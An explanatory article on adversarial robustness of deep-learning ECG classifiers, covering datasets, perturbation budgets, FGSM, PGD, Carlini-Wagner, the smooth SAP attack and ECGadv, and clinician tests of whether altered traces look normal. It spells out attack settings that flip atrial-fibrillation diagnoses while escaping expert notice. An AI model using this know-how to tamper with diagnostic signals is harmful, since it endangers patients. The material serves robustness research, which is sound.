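# Adversarial robustness of ECG and other medical signal classifiers under gradient attacks

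## ECG classifiers, white-box attacks and robustness curves

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as voltage over time, using electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to find rhythm disturbances, signs of a heart attack and many other problems, and over the past decade deep neural networks have increasingly been used to read it. These networks are accurate on ordinary recordings but vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Someone who knows the network can compute a change to the signal, often too small to notice on the trace, that turns a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier stays correct under such changes. Researchers usually report it as a curve of accuracy against the maximum size of the change allowed.

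### The trace and the diagnosis

A healthy heartbeat appears on an ECG as a small P wave when the atria (the upper chambers of the heart) activate, a tall, narrow QRS complex when the ventricles activate, and a broader T wave when the ventricles recover. A lead is one view of this activity, measured as the voltage between particular places on the body. Clinics have traditionally recorded twelve leads and portable Holter monitors five to seven, according to Wiedeman and Wang's *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (2024), but single-lead devices have become more common for continuous monitoring.

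Much of the attack literature concerns atrial fibrillation (AF), in which the atria fire rapidly and without coordination. The P wave disappears and the intervals between QRS complexes become irregular. The detection method in *Short Single-Lead ECG Signal Delineation-Based Deep Learning* relies on these signs together with a fast heart rate. AF is the most common sustained arrhythmia and affects 1–2% of the general population, according to *Prototype Learning for Medical Time Series Classification via Human–Machine Collaboration*. It is rarely an emergency in itself, but misdiagnosing it as normal may raise the risk of stroke and heart failure, as Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, where they altered AF recordings so that a network labelled them normal.

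The harm from a missed case of AF is less settled. Wiedeman and Wang cite a systematic review that linked AF to heart failure and death from any cause, but also a randomised trial in which continuous AF monitoring with an implanted recorder did not reduce the risk of stroke in people with at least one risk factor for it. A false "normal" presumably matters most where the diagnosis would have changed the treatment, typically by starting an anticoagulant, but plain accuracy weights all errors equally.

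### Beats, recordings and four datasets

A digital ECG is a list of numbers. A classifier turns the list into one score per diagnosis and outputs the diagnosis with the highest score.

A beat-level classifier labels one heartbeat at a time, while a recording-level classifier gives the whole strip a single diagnosis. Ma and Liang (2021) tested both kinds in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their beat-level network takes 187 numbers, with zeros as padding for short beats, and assigns each beat to one of five categories: normal and related beats, premature beats from above the ventricles, beats that start in the ventricles, fusions of a ventricular and a normal beat, and paced or unclassifiable beats. Their recording-level network takes eight leads of 33,792 numbers each, about 68 seconds at 500 numbers a second, and chooses among nine diagnoses.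 Ma and Liang dropped the other four of the twelve leads because these eight determine them. An attacker can therefore adjust 187 numbers in the beat-level case and up to 270,336 in the recording-level case.

Both networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small learned filters along the signal. Wiedeman and Wang describe this as the dominant design for detecting arrhythmias. Larger models have since appeared. *Benchmarking ECG Foundational Models* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) compared eight ECG foundation models, most of which have millions of parameters and were pretrained on hundreds of thousands or millions of recordings. On adult ECG interpretation, three consistently outperformed strong models without such pretraining.

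Four public datasets recur in the robustness studies.

| Dataset | Recordings | Leads | Samples per second | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | 48 of about half an hour, from 47 people | 2 | 360 | One per beat, about 110,000 in all |
| CPSC2018 | 6,877, mostly of 6–60 seconds | 12 | 500 | Nine classes, per recording |
| PhysioNet/CinC 2017 | 8,528 public, of 9–61 seconds | 1 | 300 | Four classes, per recording |
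| PTB-XL | 21,837 of 10 seconds, from 18,885 patients | 12 | 500 and 100 | Several possible per recording |

MIT-BIH is the oldest, and it does not represent ordinary patients. According to *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005), the compilers picked 23 excerpts at random from about 4,000 day-long recordings that a Boston hospital made between 1975 and 1979, and chose the other 25 to include uncommon but clinically important arrhythmias. Two cardiologists independently reviewed every excerpt. Ma and Liang use a processed version that consists of single beats from just 47 people, with 87,554 beats for training and 21,892 for testing.

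CPSC2018, the dataset of the 2018 China Physiological Signal Challenge, pools recordings from 11 hospitals, as *RT-AFNet* describes. For the PhysioNet/CinC 2017 data, patients recorded themselves on a handheld single-lead device. Clifford, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording*, count 12,186 recordings in the full competition, of which 8,528 are public. The four classes are normal rhythm, AF, other rhythm and noise. Papers disagree on the class sizes. Han and colleagues count 758 AF recordings and 279 noise recordings, whereas *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation Using 1D Convolutional Neural Network* reports 771 and 46. These differences, probably due to different releases of the labels, make scores on the noise class hard to compare between studies.

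PTB-XL is the largest of the four. The table uses the counts from the original paper, *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (2020). ECGBench's catalogue entry, *PTB-XL*, gives slightly lower counts, 21,799 records from 18,869 patients, and lists 71 possible statements in five broad groups. One record can carry several statements, so Al-Masud and colleagues score models on such data with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random recording with the condition above a random one without it.

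### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

An attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of small numbers, to the original signal x. The sum x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier labels it wrongly even though the true diagnosis has not changed. Han and colleagues also require that the result still look like a real input. A computer can immediately check whether the label changed, but checking whether the diagnosis stayed the same requires someone who can read an ECG. Asking a cardiologist about every test signal at every perturbation size would be slow and expensive, so most studies set a numerical limit on δ and assume that any perturbation within it leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

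In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and weights, and can use them to compute gradients, the rates at which the network's error changes with each number in the signal. The sign of each gradient gives the direction to change that number to increase the error. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit signals and observe the outputs. Ma and Liang describe two ways to do this. The attacker can train a substitute network on the target's outputs and attack the substitute, hoping that the same perturbation works on the target, or estimate the gradients from a large number of queries, which takes a lot of computing time. They consider black-box attacks harder to carry out and less likely to succeed, and they test white-box attacks because a defender should plan for the worst case. Few outsiders would have the weights of a commercial device, but an insider would,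 as would anyone attacking a model with published weights.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Han and colleagues used targeted attacks to get AF recordings classified as "normal" and untargeted attacks on recordings of the other three classes. Targeted attacks are closer to what a fraudster would want. Wiedeman and Wang relay the worry that malware could alter a signal on its way to the classifier to trigger a profitable diagnosis, without changing the model. Percentages for the two kinds of attack are not directly comparable, because with four or nine classes an untargeted attack has more ways to succeed.

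### Norms, budgets and three kinds of accuracy

To limit the perturbation, researchers need a single number for its size. The usual choice is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any one sample of the signal:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δₜ|, over all samples t.

The main alternative, the L2 norm, adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the root:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

The budget, ε, is the largest norm that the attacker may use. Unless a study says otherwise, ε refers to the L-infinity norm.

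If an attacker changes each of the 187 numbers in a beat by 0.01, the perturbation has an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 0.01 × √187, or about 0.137. A single spike of 0.137 at one sample has the same L2 norm, but its L-infinity norm is almost fourteen times as large. An L-infinity budget of ε = 0.01 therefore allows the small change across the whole beat but not the spike. The same budget allows a larger L2 norm in longer recordings, reaching 5.2 across 270,336 numbers.

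Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test signals that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Experiments cannot try every perturbation, so they measure accuracy under attack, the share of signals that the classifier still labels correctly after one particular attack. If the attack fails on 60 signals out of 100, robust accuracy is at most 60%, because a stronger attack might succeed on some of those 60. No attack, however strong, can establish a lower bound above zero, and only a mathematical proof can.

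Some papers instead report an attack success rate, usually the share of originally correct signals whose label the attack changed. With this definition, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate. Readers who skip this conversion may compare percentages with different denominators.

### What a budget is in millivolts

A perturbation budget ε can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the signal. For the CPSC2018 data, Ma and Liang divide each lead by its largest absolute value, so its values lie between −1 and 1. An ε of 0.01 is therefore 1% of that lead's peak. If the lead peaks at 1 mV, the attacker can change each sample by up to 0.01 mV. On standard ECG paper, where 1 mV is 10 mm high, that is 0.1 mm.

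Han and colleagues set ε to 10 on the PhysioNet/CinC 2017 data without giving a unit. The unit appears to be the microvolt, because the header of recording A01350 in PhysioNet's *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* specifies 1,000 units per millivolt. An ε of 10 would then be 0.01 mV. This assumes that the network received the stored values without rescaling. The attack's step size of 1 and the random noise with a standard deviation of 5 in a later test are consistent with that assumption, since either would swamp the heartbeat in a signal between −1 and 1.

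On a lead that peaks at 1 mV, budgets of 0.01 and 10 probably describe the same perturbation size. On leads with a different peak, the sizes differ because the first budget scales with the peak and the second is fixed.

| Budget as published | Lead that peaks at 1 mV | Lead that peaks at 0.5 mV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, peak scaled to 1 (Ma and Liang) | 0.01 mV | 0.005 mV |
| 0.1, peak scaled to 1 (Ma and Liang) | 0.1 mV | 0.05 mV |
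| 10, if in stored units (Han and colleagues) | 0.01 mV | 0.01 mV |
| 100, if in stored units (Wiedeman and Wang) | 0.1 mV | 0.1 mV |

Both conventions can appear in one paper. Wiedeman and Wang use attack budgets from 10 to 100 on the PhysioNet/CinC 2017 data and from 0.025 to 0.175 on CPSC2018. The first budgets are hundreds of times larger numerically, but the attacks are not necessarily stronger by that factor because the signals are on different scales. Scaling by the peak can also distort the budget when one large artefact, such as one from a loose electrode, sets the peak for a whole lead. The heartbeat then shrinks on the new scale while ε stays the same, so the attacker can make larger changes relative to the waves that carry the diagnosis.

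ECG waves differ greatly in height. A normal P wave is at most about 0.25 mV tall, often less, and its absence is one sign of atrial fibrillation. A perturbation of 0.01 mV is small compared with a P wave, but one of 0.1 mV is large enough that the assumption of an unchanged true diagnosis needs checking.

### One robustness curve

Ma and Liang trained a 30-layer convolutional network on the MIT-BIH beats with no defence and attacked it with 100-PGD, a white-box method that takes 100 small steps along the gradient. Accuracy fell from 93.83% on clean beats to 76.34% at a perturbation budget of 0.01, 17.71% at 0.03 and 1.56% at 0.05. At 0.1 it reached zero, meaning the network misclassified every beat in the test set under attack.

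Linear interpolation between the measured points gives 50% at a budget of about 0.019, or 0.019 mV on a lead that peaks at 1 mV. The equipment that digitised the MIT-BIH tapes had a 10 mV range and, according to Moody and Mark, 11-bit resolution, which gives 2,048 levels of about 0.005 mV each. An attacker could therefore spoil about half of the network's answers by changing each sample by at most about four digitisation steps.

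Ma and Liang balanced the test set across five classes, so random guessing would score 20%. The network's accuracy is already below that at a perturbation size of 0.03. If the perturbation only removed information from the signal, accuracy would stay near chance. An attack can push accuracy to zero because it steers each beat toward a wrong label, so a score of zero is not evidence that the diagnostic information is gone from the trace.

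Ma and Liang judged MIT-BIH beats hardly recognisable to the eye once the perturbation budget exceeds 0.1, and they left larger budgets out of their summary score. For the CPSC2018 recordings, they set the limit at 0.01 because the added noise becomes noticeable above that level.

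## How gradient attacks work and what theory predicts

The 100-PGD attack that reduced the performance of Ma and Liang's network to zero uses gradients, as training does. Training measures the network's error with a loss function, L, usually the cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct diagnosis a high probability. It computes how the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The attack keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each point in the signal, and adjusts the signal to increase the loss.

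### One step: FGSM

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the original signal x, a list with one slope per sample. For a small perturbation δ, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker wants the largest possible sum while keeping every δₜ within ±ε. Each term depends on a single sample, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where the slope is positive the best change is +ε, and where it is negative the best change is −ε. The whole perturbation is therefore

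δ = ε · sign(g),

and it raises the approximate loss by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one gradient computation per signal. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

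FGSM uses the sign of the gradient g because its budget is an L-infinity limit, and it moves every sample by the full ε, however shallow the slope. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation is proportional to g, so most of the change goes to the samples with the steepest slopes. On an ECG, the FGSM perturbation jumps abruptly between +ε and −ε. Han and colleagues developed the smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP) attack to avoid these square-wave artefacts.

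For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. In a deep network the slopes change as the signal changes, so a single step based on the slopes at x may miss the worst perturbation.

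### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the slopes along the way:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇L(xᵏ)) ).

Here xᵏ is the signal after k steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection back to within the budget. The attacker starts either at the clean signal, as Han and colleagues did, or at a random point within the budget, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) did in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. At each step the attacker computes the gradient at the current signal and moves every sample by α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The projection then moves any sample outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. If a sample was originally 0.300 and ε is 0.01, it must stay between 0.290 and 0.310, so the projection moves a value of 0.312 back to 0.310.

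The step size and number of steps have to suit the budget. Han and colleagues began with a budget of ε = 10, a step size of α = 1 and 20 steps, just enough to move a sample across its whole allowed range. Ma and Liang give 0.01 as the default step size. If they kept it at a budget of 0.01 and started from the clean signal, one step would use the whole budget, and the attack could only shift each sample by −ε, 0 or +ε. A smaller step would allow a finer search and perhaps a stronger attack.

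Using more steps and more starting points in an attack can lower the measured accuracy without any change to the model. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist attacks, then attacked it with a fixed perturbation budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% after 40 PGD steps, 91.8% after 100 steps, and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. The gap was wider on small colour photographs, where accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% after 20 PGD steps. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that random restarts help most attacks, especially against models trained for robustness.

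Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The clustering supports using PGD as a standard test, but they acknowledged that it does not rule out rare perturbations with a much higher loss.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

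FGSM and PGD fix the budget and maximise the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead searched for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where f is positive while some other label outscores the target and drops to zero once the target has the top score. If the constant c is too small, the optimiser hardly changes the signal and the label stays correct. If c is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for a suitable c, running up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value they tried.

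A minimum-size attack finds one perturbation per signal, each with its own size, so it does not test a fixed set of budgets. Ma and Liang preferred PGD because it let them set the noise level. Results from a minimum-size attack can still yield a robustness curve if the researcher counts, for each ε, the signals for which the attack found no successful perturbation of that size or smaller.

### A linear example with one heartbeat

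Consider a classifier that multiplies each sample by a weight, adds up the products and chooses between two diagnoses according to whether the total is above or below zero. It reads one MIT-BIH beat of 187 samples, each weight is 0.05 in size with either sign, and ε is 0.01. The attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, so all the contributions add up:

187 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0935.

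Now suppose that coin tosses decide the signs. Every sample still changes by 0.01, but most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift, measured as a standard deviation, is

√187 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0068.

The ratio between the two is √187, or about 14. If the total for a beat is 0.03, an attacker can bring it to zero with a budget of about 0.0032. Random signs at the full budget of 0.01 would do so only if they shifted the total by more than four standard deviations in the right direction, which happens in fewer than one draw in 100,000. The classifier would seem almost immune to random noise at this amplitude but would fail under an attack about a third as large.

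The ratio grows with the length of the input.

| Input | Numbers the attacker can change | Worst case ÷ typical random shift |
|---|---|---|
| One MIT-BIH beat | 187 | 14 |
| 30 seconds of PhysioNet/CinC 2017 | 9,000 | 95 |
| Six seconds of CPSC2018, eight leads | 24,000 | 155 |
| PTB-XL at 500 samples per second, twelve leads | 60,000 | 245 |
| Full CPSC2018 input, eight leads | 270,336 | 520 |

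The figure of 520 is an upper limit. Ma and Liang padded short recordings with zeros to 33,792 samples per lead and designed the network to ignore the padding, so many of the 270,336 entries are useless to an attacker. Unequal weights also lower the ratio. A classifier that put equal weight on ten samples and none on the rest would have a ratio of √10, about 3, however long the recording.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a related result for the L2 norm. In a linear classifier with d inputs, a perturbation in a random direction must typically be about √d times as large as the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface where two labels tie, is nearly flat. This condition is strict, since for random noise on 187 inputs, the largest spheres that fit against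 the boundary on both sides must have radii over 900 times the distance from the signal to the boundary. The theorem does not cover more curved boundaries, but Fawzi and colleagues found that its estimates were close for several image networks. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) likewise reports that most networks used in practice fail under random noise only when its variance is very large.

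An attacker benefits even from partial control over the direction of the perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues also studied attackers who can only combine m random directions, and found that the smallest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times as large as an unrestricted attacker needs, where d is the length of the input. If m is 1% of d, the factor is 10, whatever the length of the input.

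The same cancellation makes random noise a poor substitute for attacks in training. Goodfellow and colleagues' undefended digit network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at a budget of 0.25. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

### Where the linear picture breaks down

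Most of these networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning its slopes stay constant until a unit switches on or off. To derive their defence, Ma and Liang assume that a small enough perturbation leaves the slopes nearly the same.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this assumption in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Their method finds every linear piece of a network along a straight line, and they applied it to the line between an image and its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, and the gradients along it differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. They concluded that the measurements falsify the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

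Carlini and Wagner had reached a more favourable result. On 1,000 images from each of two datasets, they tracked the target label's score, before its conversion to a probability, along the line from each image to its adversarial version. The score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold because Sotoudeh and Thakur compared slopes in every input direction, while Carlini and Wagner followed one score along one line. Slopes in other directions can change a great deal while that score still rises almost linearly. The two studies also used different attacks.

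The loss is much less linear than the scores. A confident network has a nearly flat loss around a clean signal, because small changes barely affect a probability close to 1. For one objective based on cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the clean image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. The first-order formula would badly underestimate the damage here. FGSM and PGD can still work because they use only the sign of each gradient component. They can fail if the components round to zero or point the wrong way, which is called gradient masking.

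The gradient at the original input becomes less useful for an attack as the perturbation budget grows. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM came close to PGD at small budgets, where the loss is often nearly linear, but that successful perturbations aligned less with that gradient at larger budgets. FGSM and PGD curves for the same classifier should therefore start close together and separate as the budget increases.

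### Why true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget

A larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does. Let R(ε) be a model's robust accuracy at budget ε. If some perturbation of size 0.01 or less produces a wrong label, the same perturbation is available at a budget of 0.02. Any signal that is safe at 0.02 must therefore also be safe at 0.01. In general,

R(ε₂) ≤ R(ε₁) whenever ε₁ < ε₂,

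and R(0) is the clean accuracy. The argument holds for any model and needs no assumption about linearity.

Measured accuracy under attack can still rise as the budget ε grows, because the attack may miss a perturbation that would fool the classifier. FGSM always moves to the edge of the budget, so at a larger ε it can jump over a region that the classifier mislabels and land where the label is correct again. A rise in a published curve beyond sampling noise is therefore a sign that the attack was too weak at the larger budget. Researchers can correct for this by counting a signal as misclassified at every budget above the smallest one at which any attack succeeded.

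Testing at very large budgets is another way to check reported robustness. Mądry and colleagues criticised an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, measured using only FGSM. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every image the same grey. Similarly, if the largest absolute value in each ECG beat is 1, a budget of 1 is enough to turn every beat into a flat line at zero. The network must then assign all beats to the same class, so its true robust accuracy on five equally common classes is at most 20%.

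### Why ordinary training produces fragile networks

Han and colleagues' ECG results do not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets of error between the training examples. Early explanations blamed extreme nonlinearity and overfitting, which might leave such pockets. Han and colleagues made 1,000 versions of one adversarial ECG by adding random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them. Across the test set, noisy versions remained adversarial for 87.6% of the signals they had successfully attacked.

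Goodfellow and colleagues argued that near-linear behaviour with many inputs is enough to make a network vulnerable, as in the heartbeat example. If the average weight size is fixed, the worst-case shift in the output grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this estimate in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Standard methods set initial weights roughly in proportion to 1/√d, so vulnerability should grow as √d instead. They proved this for a broad class of untrained ReLU networks, including convolutional ones. The proof does not cover networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer. Ma and Liang's beat-level network is based on a design that has these connections.

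To test whether the prediction holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged small photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. This added no information and left clean accuracy unchanged, but both the slopes and the vulnerability rose roughly with √d. This is good evidence that the classifier, and not just the data, can cause the vulnerability. Training on PGD examples weakened the effect and, at high strength, removed it, so a classifier with long inputs need not be fragile. A similar ECG test would be easy to run, because PTB-XL comes at both 100 and 500 samples per second. The √d rule predicts that a classifier trained at the higher rate would be about 2.2 times as vulnerable.

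Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the robustly trained networks they examined had as few as one-fifth as many linear pieces as ordinary ones over the same distance, which counts against the idea that networks are fragile because they are too linear. Large slopes remain a plausible cause, since a linear function can have a small slope. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, average slope size predicted vulnerability almost perfectly across several training methods.

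Too little training data may also explain the vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, slopes shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. They cite a claim by Schmidt and colleagues that robust training needs more data to carry over to new examples, but suggest that a different network design might help instead. For ECGs, Ma and Liang expect that labelling CPSC2018 beat by beat would improve robustness by providing more training examples. In the experiment with enlarged photographs, however, vulnerability changed while the number of images stayed the same, so a lack of data cannot be the whole explanation.

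Results from Ma and Liang's undefended networks don't distinguish between the two explanations. At a budget of 0.01, the beat-level network kept 76% accuracy, while the recording-level network's accuracy fell close to zero. The recording-level input is 1,446 times as long, which is consistent with the dimension argument, but that network also had far less training data, with 5,905 recordings against 70,043 beats (though the beats came from at most 47 people). The tasks and network designs also differ.

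Networks may also be vulnerable because they learn patterns that predict the diagnosis in the dataset but change under tiny perturbations. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, whether or not a cardiologist would use it. Han and colleagues suggest that people are more robust because they rely on coarser features, such as the interval between heartbeats and the shape of the P wave. A change of 0.01 mV can hardly move a 1 mV QRS peak, so a classifier that used only the intervals between heartbeats should withstand it. Networks that fail under such a small change must be responding to something else in the trace.

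Some of the image results fit this account. Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier distinguished 3s from 7s with 98.4% accuracy, but the most damaging perturbation did not look to a human like anything that separates the two digits. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the last few points of clean accuracy came with much larger slopes and a severe loss of robustness, as expected if late training picks up useful but brittle patterns. Neither result shows what those patterns are, and overfitting could also explain the second. Han and colleagues did not test their remark about coarse features. A direct test would be to train one network on intervals and wave shapes and another on the raw signal, then attack both by perturbing the original voltages within the same budget.

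## Attacks on standard ECG classifiers, checked by clinicians

In an early experiment that later ECG papers still cite, Han and colleagues attacked an ECG classifier and asked clinicians to check the altered traces. They trained a 13-layer convolutional network, which they describe as a winner of the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, on 90% of the 8,528 public single-lead recordings. On the other 10%, about 850 recordings, its accuracy averaged 0.88 across normal rhythm, AF and other rhythms.

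The attack by Han and colleagues changed the label of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly, so accuracy fell from 88% to roughly 23% (0.88 × 0.26). They report results only for a budget of 10 (probably 0.01 mV). In the two examples they illustrate, the network switched from normal rhythm (99% confidence) to AF (100%), and from AF (100%) to normal rhythm (100%). A safeguard that sends only low-confidence results to a human would have missed both errors.

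### Square waves and the smooth attack

Ordinary PGD produces odd-looking ECGs because a sample whose gradient keeps the same sign moves steadily to the edge of the budget and stays there. If the next sample moves to the opposite edge, the perturbation jumps by 20 units in 1/300 of a second. Runs of samples with the same sign form flat tops between the jumps, which adds a small square wave that no heart produces to the heartbeat.

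Han and colleagues' smooth attack, SAP, adds a weighted average of the perturbation instead of the perturbation itself:

x_adv(θ) = x + (1/m) · [θ ⊛ K(s₁, σ₁) + … + θ ⊛ K(sₘ, σₘ)].

θ is a list of adjustable numbers, one for each sample of the signal. K(s, σ) is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped set of s weights that add up to one, and σ sets the bell's width. The symbol ⊛ stands for convolution, which replaces each number in θ with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Han and colleagues used five kernels, 5 to 19 samples long, or 17 to 63 milliseconds at 300 samples per second.

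The attack runs 20 steps of ordinary PGD to get the initial θ. In each of 40 further steps, it smooths θ, adds the result to the ECG, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, moves every entry of θ by 1 according to the sign of its gradient, and clips θ to between −10 and 10. Because the weights in each kernel are positive and add up to one, the smoothed perturbation also stays between −10 and 10. With these five kernels, the largest possible jump in the perturbation between neighbouring samples falls from 20 units to about 3.3.

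Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation would be simpler but would remove much of it. A perturbation that alternates between +10 and −10 at every sample shrinks to about 0.4 under these kernels. SAP takes the smoothing into account during the search, so it tends to find changes that remain after smoothing.

An ordinary PGD attacker could also use any smooth perturbation within the same budget, so the 74% success rate is a minimum for what an attacker who ignores how the trace looks could achieve at a budget of 10. Smoothness also makes the attack harder to filter out. *CPR* (2025), which proposes a defence based on causal features of the heartbeat, still treats SAP as a main threat because its waveforms look biologically plausible and get past conventional frequency filters.

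### What the two clinicians saw

Han and colleagues recruited a board-certified medicine specialist and a specialist in cardiac electrophysiology, the branch of cardiology that deals with rhythm disorders. Each judged whether the original ECG and its adversarial version belonged to the same class in 250 pairs. They said yes for an average of 246.5 pairs (98.6%).

In a second task, the clinicians had to pick out the adversarial ECG in each of 100 pairs. They averaged 95% correct when the attack was ordinary PGD and 62% when it was SAP.

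| Task | Pairs | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Same class as the original? (SAP) | 250 | 98.6% "same" |
| Which one did PGD alter? | 100 | 95% correct |
| Which one did SAP alter? | 100 | 62% correct |

Guessing would give a score of 50% in the second task. A reader who saw the difference in about 24 of the 100 pairs and guessed on the rest would score 62%, and one who saw it in 90 would score 95%. On the SAP pairs, the electrophysiologist scored 65% and the other specialist 59%. Over 100 pairs, 59% could be luck, but 65% probably isn't. SAP perturbations were therefore hard to see, but the preprint's description of them as "indistinguishable" is too strong, at least for an expert who can compare them with the original side by side.

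These figures come from the 2019 preprint. The journal version, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (*Nature Medicine*, 2020), describes the smoothed examples as invisible to expert evaluation. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reports two clinicians and a 1.4% error rate for that version, which matches the preprint.

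Two readers are too few to represent clinicians in general. The first task was also easier than ordinary practice, because the readers compared two nearly identical traces without having to diagnose either. A reader can correctly judge that two ECGs show the same rhythm and still misidentify it. The result is good evidence that the perturbations did not change the visible diagnosis, as the attack required. It is weaker evidence of how accurately the same clinicians would have diagnosed the altered ECGs without the originals for comparison.

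### Whether adversarial ECGs are rare

Han and colleagues ran three tests. In the first, described earlier, the network misclassified all 1,000 noisy copies of one adversarial ECG. In the second, they found pairs of these copies whose traces crossed, and joined the left part of one to the right part of the other at the crossing point. The network misclassified all of these hybrids too. In the third, they drew random values between the lowest and highest of the 1,000 copies at each moment, then smoothed the result. They did this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified every resulting trace.

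They concluded that adversarial ECGs are not rare, and an attacker does not need to find one exact perturbation. But all three tests stayed close to a perturbation that a gradient attack had already found. The added noise was also mild, with a standard deviation of 5 before smoothing and about 1.5 afterwards, against a budget of 10.

The linear argument predicts this result because random changes rarely push a signal across the decision boundary in either direction, so an ECG already on the wrong side tends to stay there. The tests therefore don't estimate how often ordinary recording noise would turn a correctly classified ECG into a misclassified one.

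### ECGadv and three cardiologists

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) took a different approach to the visibility problem in *ECGadv*. They kept the form of the Carlini-Wagner attack but changed how it measures the size of a perturbation. They argued that people judge a line by its shape, which a norm that adds up the change at each sample does not capture well.

They first considered dynamic time warping, which compares two curves after stretching them in time to line them up. It took about 12 seconds of computing per step, and each example needs hundreds of steps. They settled on a measure that takes 0.05 seconds:

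d(δ) = variance of (δₜ − δₜ₋₁).

The measure is small when the perturbation changes at a steady rate and large when that rate varies widely. Chen and colleagues describe a value of zero as a constant shift, which leaves the shape of the ECG intact. A straight ramp also scores zero, however steep, so the measure does not limit amplitude by itself. One of their variants adds a small L2 penalty, which discourages large changes.

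Chen and colleagues attacked a 34-layer network trained on the PhysioNet/CinC 2017 data. They perturbed 1,300 recordings that the network had classified correctly, targeting all three wrong labels for each recording. With the plain L2 measure, the success rate ranged from 95% to 100% depending on the pair of labels. With the smoothness measure, it was close to 100% for every pair. These rates are not comparable with Han and colleagues' 74%, because ECGadv sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation and can keep enlarging it until the label changes.

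Fifty-seven people without medical training compared pairs of adversarial ECGs with the original and chose the one that looked closer. They chose the smooth version over the L2 version in 81% of comparisons. Three cardiologists then labelled 48 ECGs in random order, 12 originals and 36 adversarial versions, without being told which was which. This is a stricter test than judging pairs, because each cardiologist had to make a diagnosis. All three gave every adversarial ECG the same label as its original.

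That makes 108 judgements without a change of diagnosis, but they cover only 12 patients' recordings. If the attack altered the visible diagnosis in one recording out of ten, a sample of 12 would include no such recording more than a quarter of the time. The cardiologists noticed some of the perturbations and attributed them to instrument noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that the diagnoses stayed the same because most changes fell in the valleys of the trace, while the cardiologists relied on the intervals between peaks.

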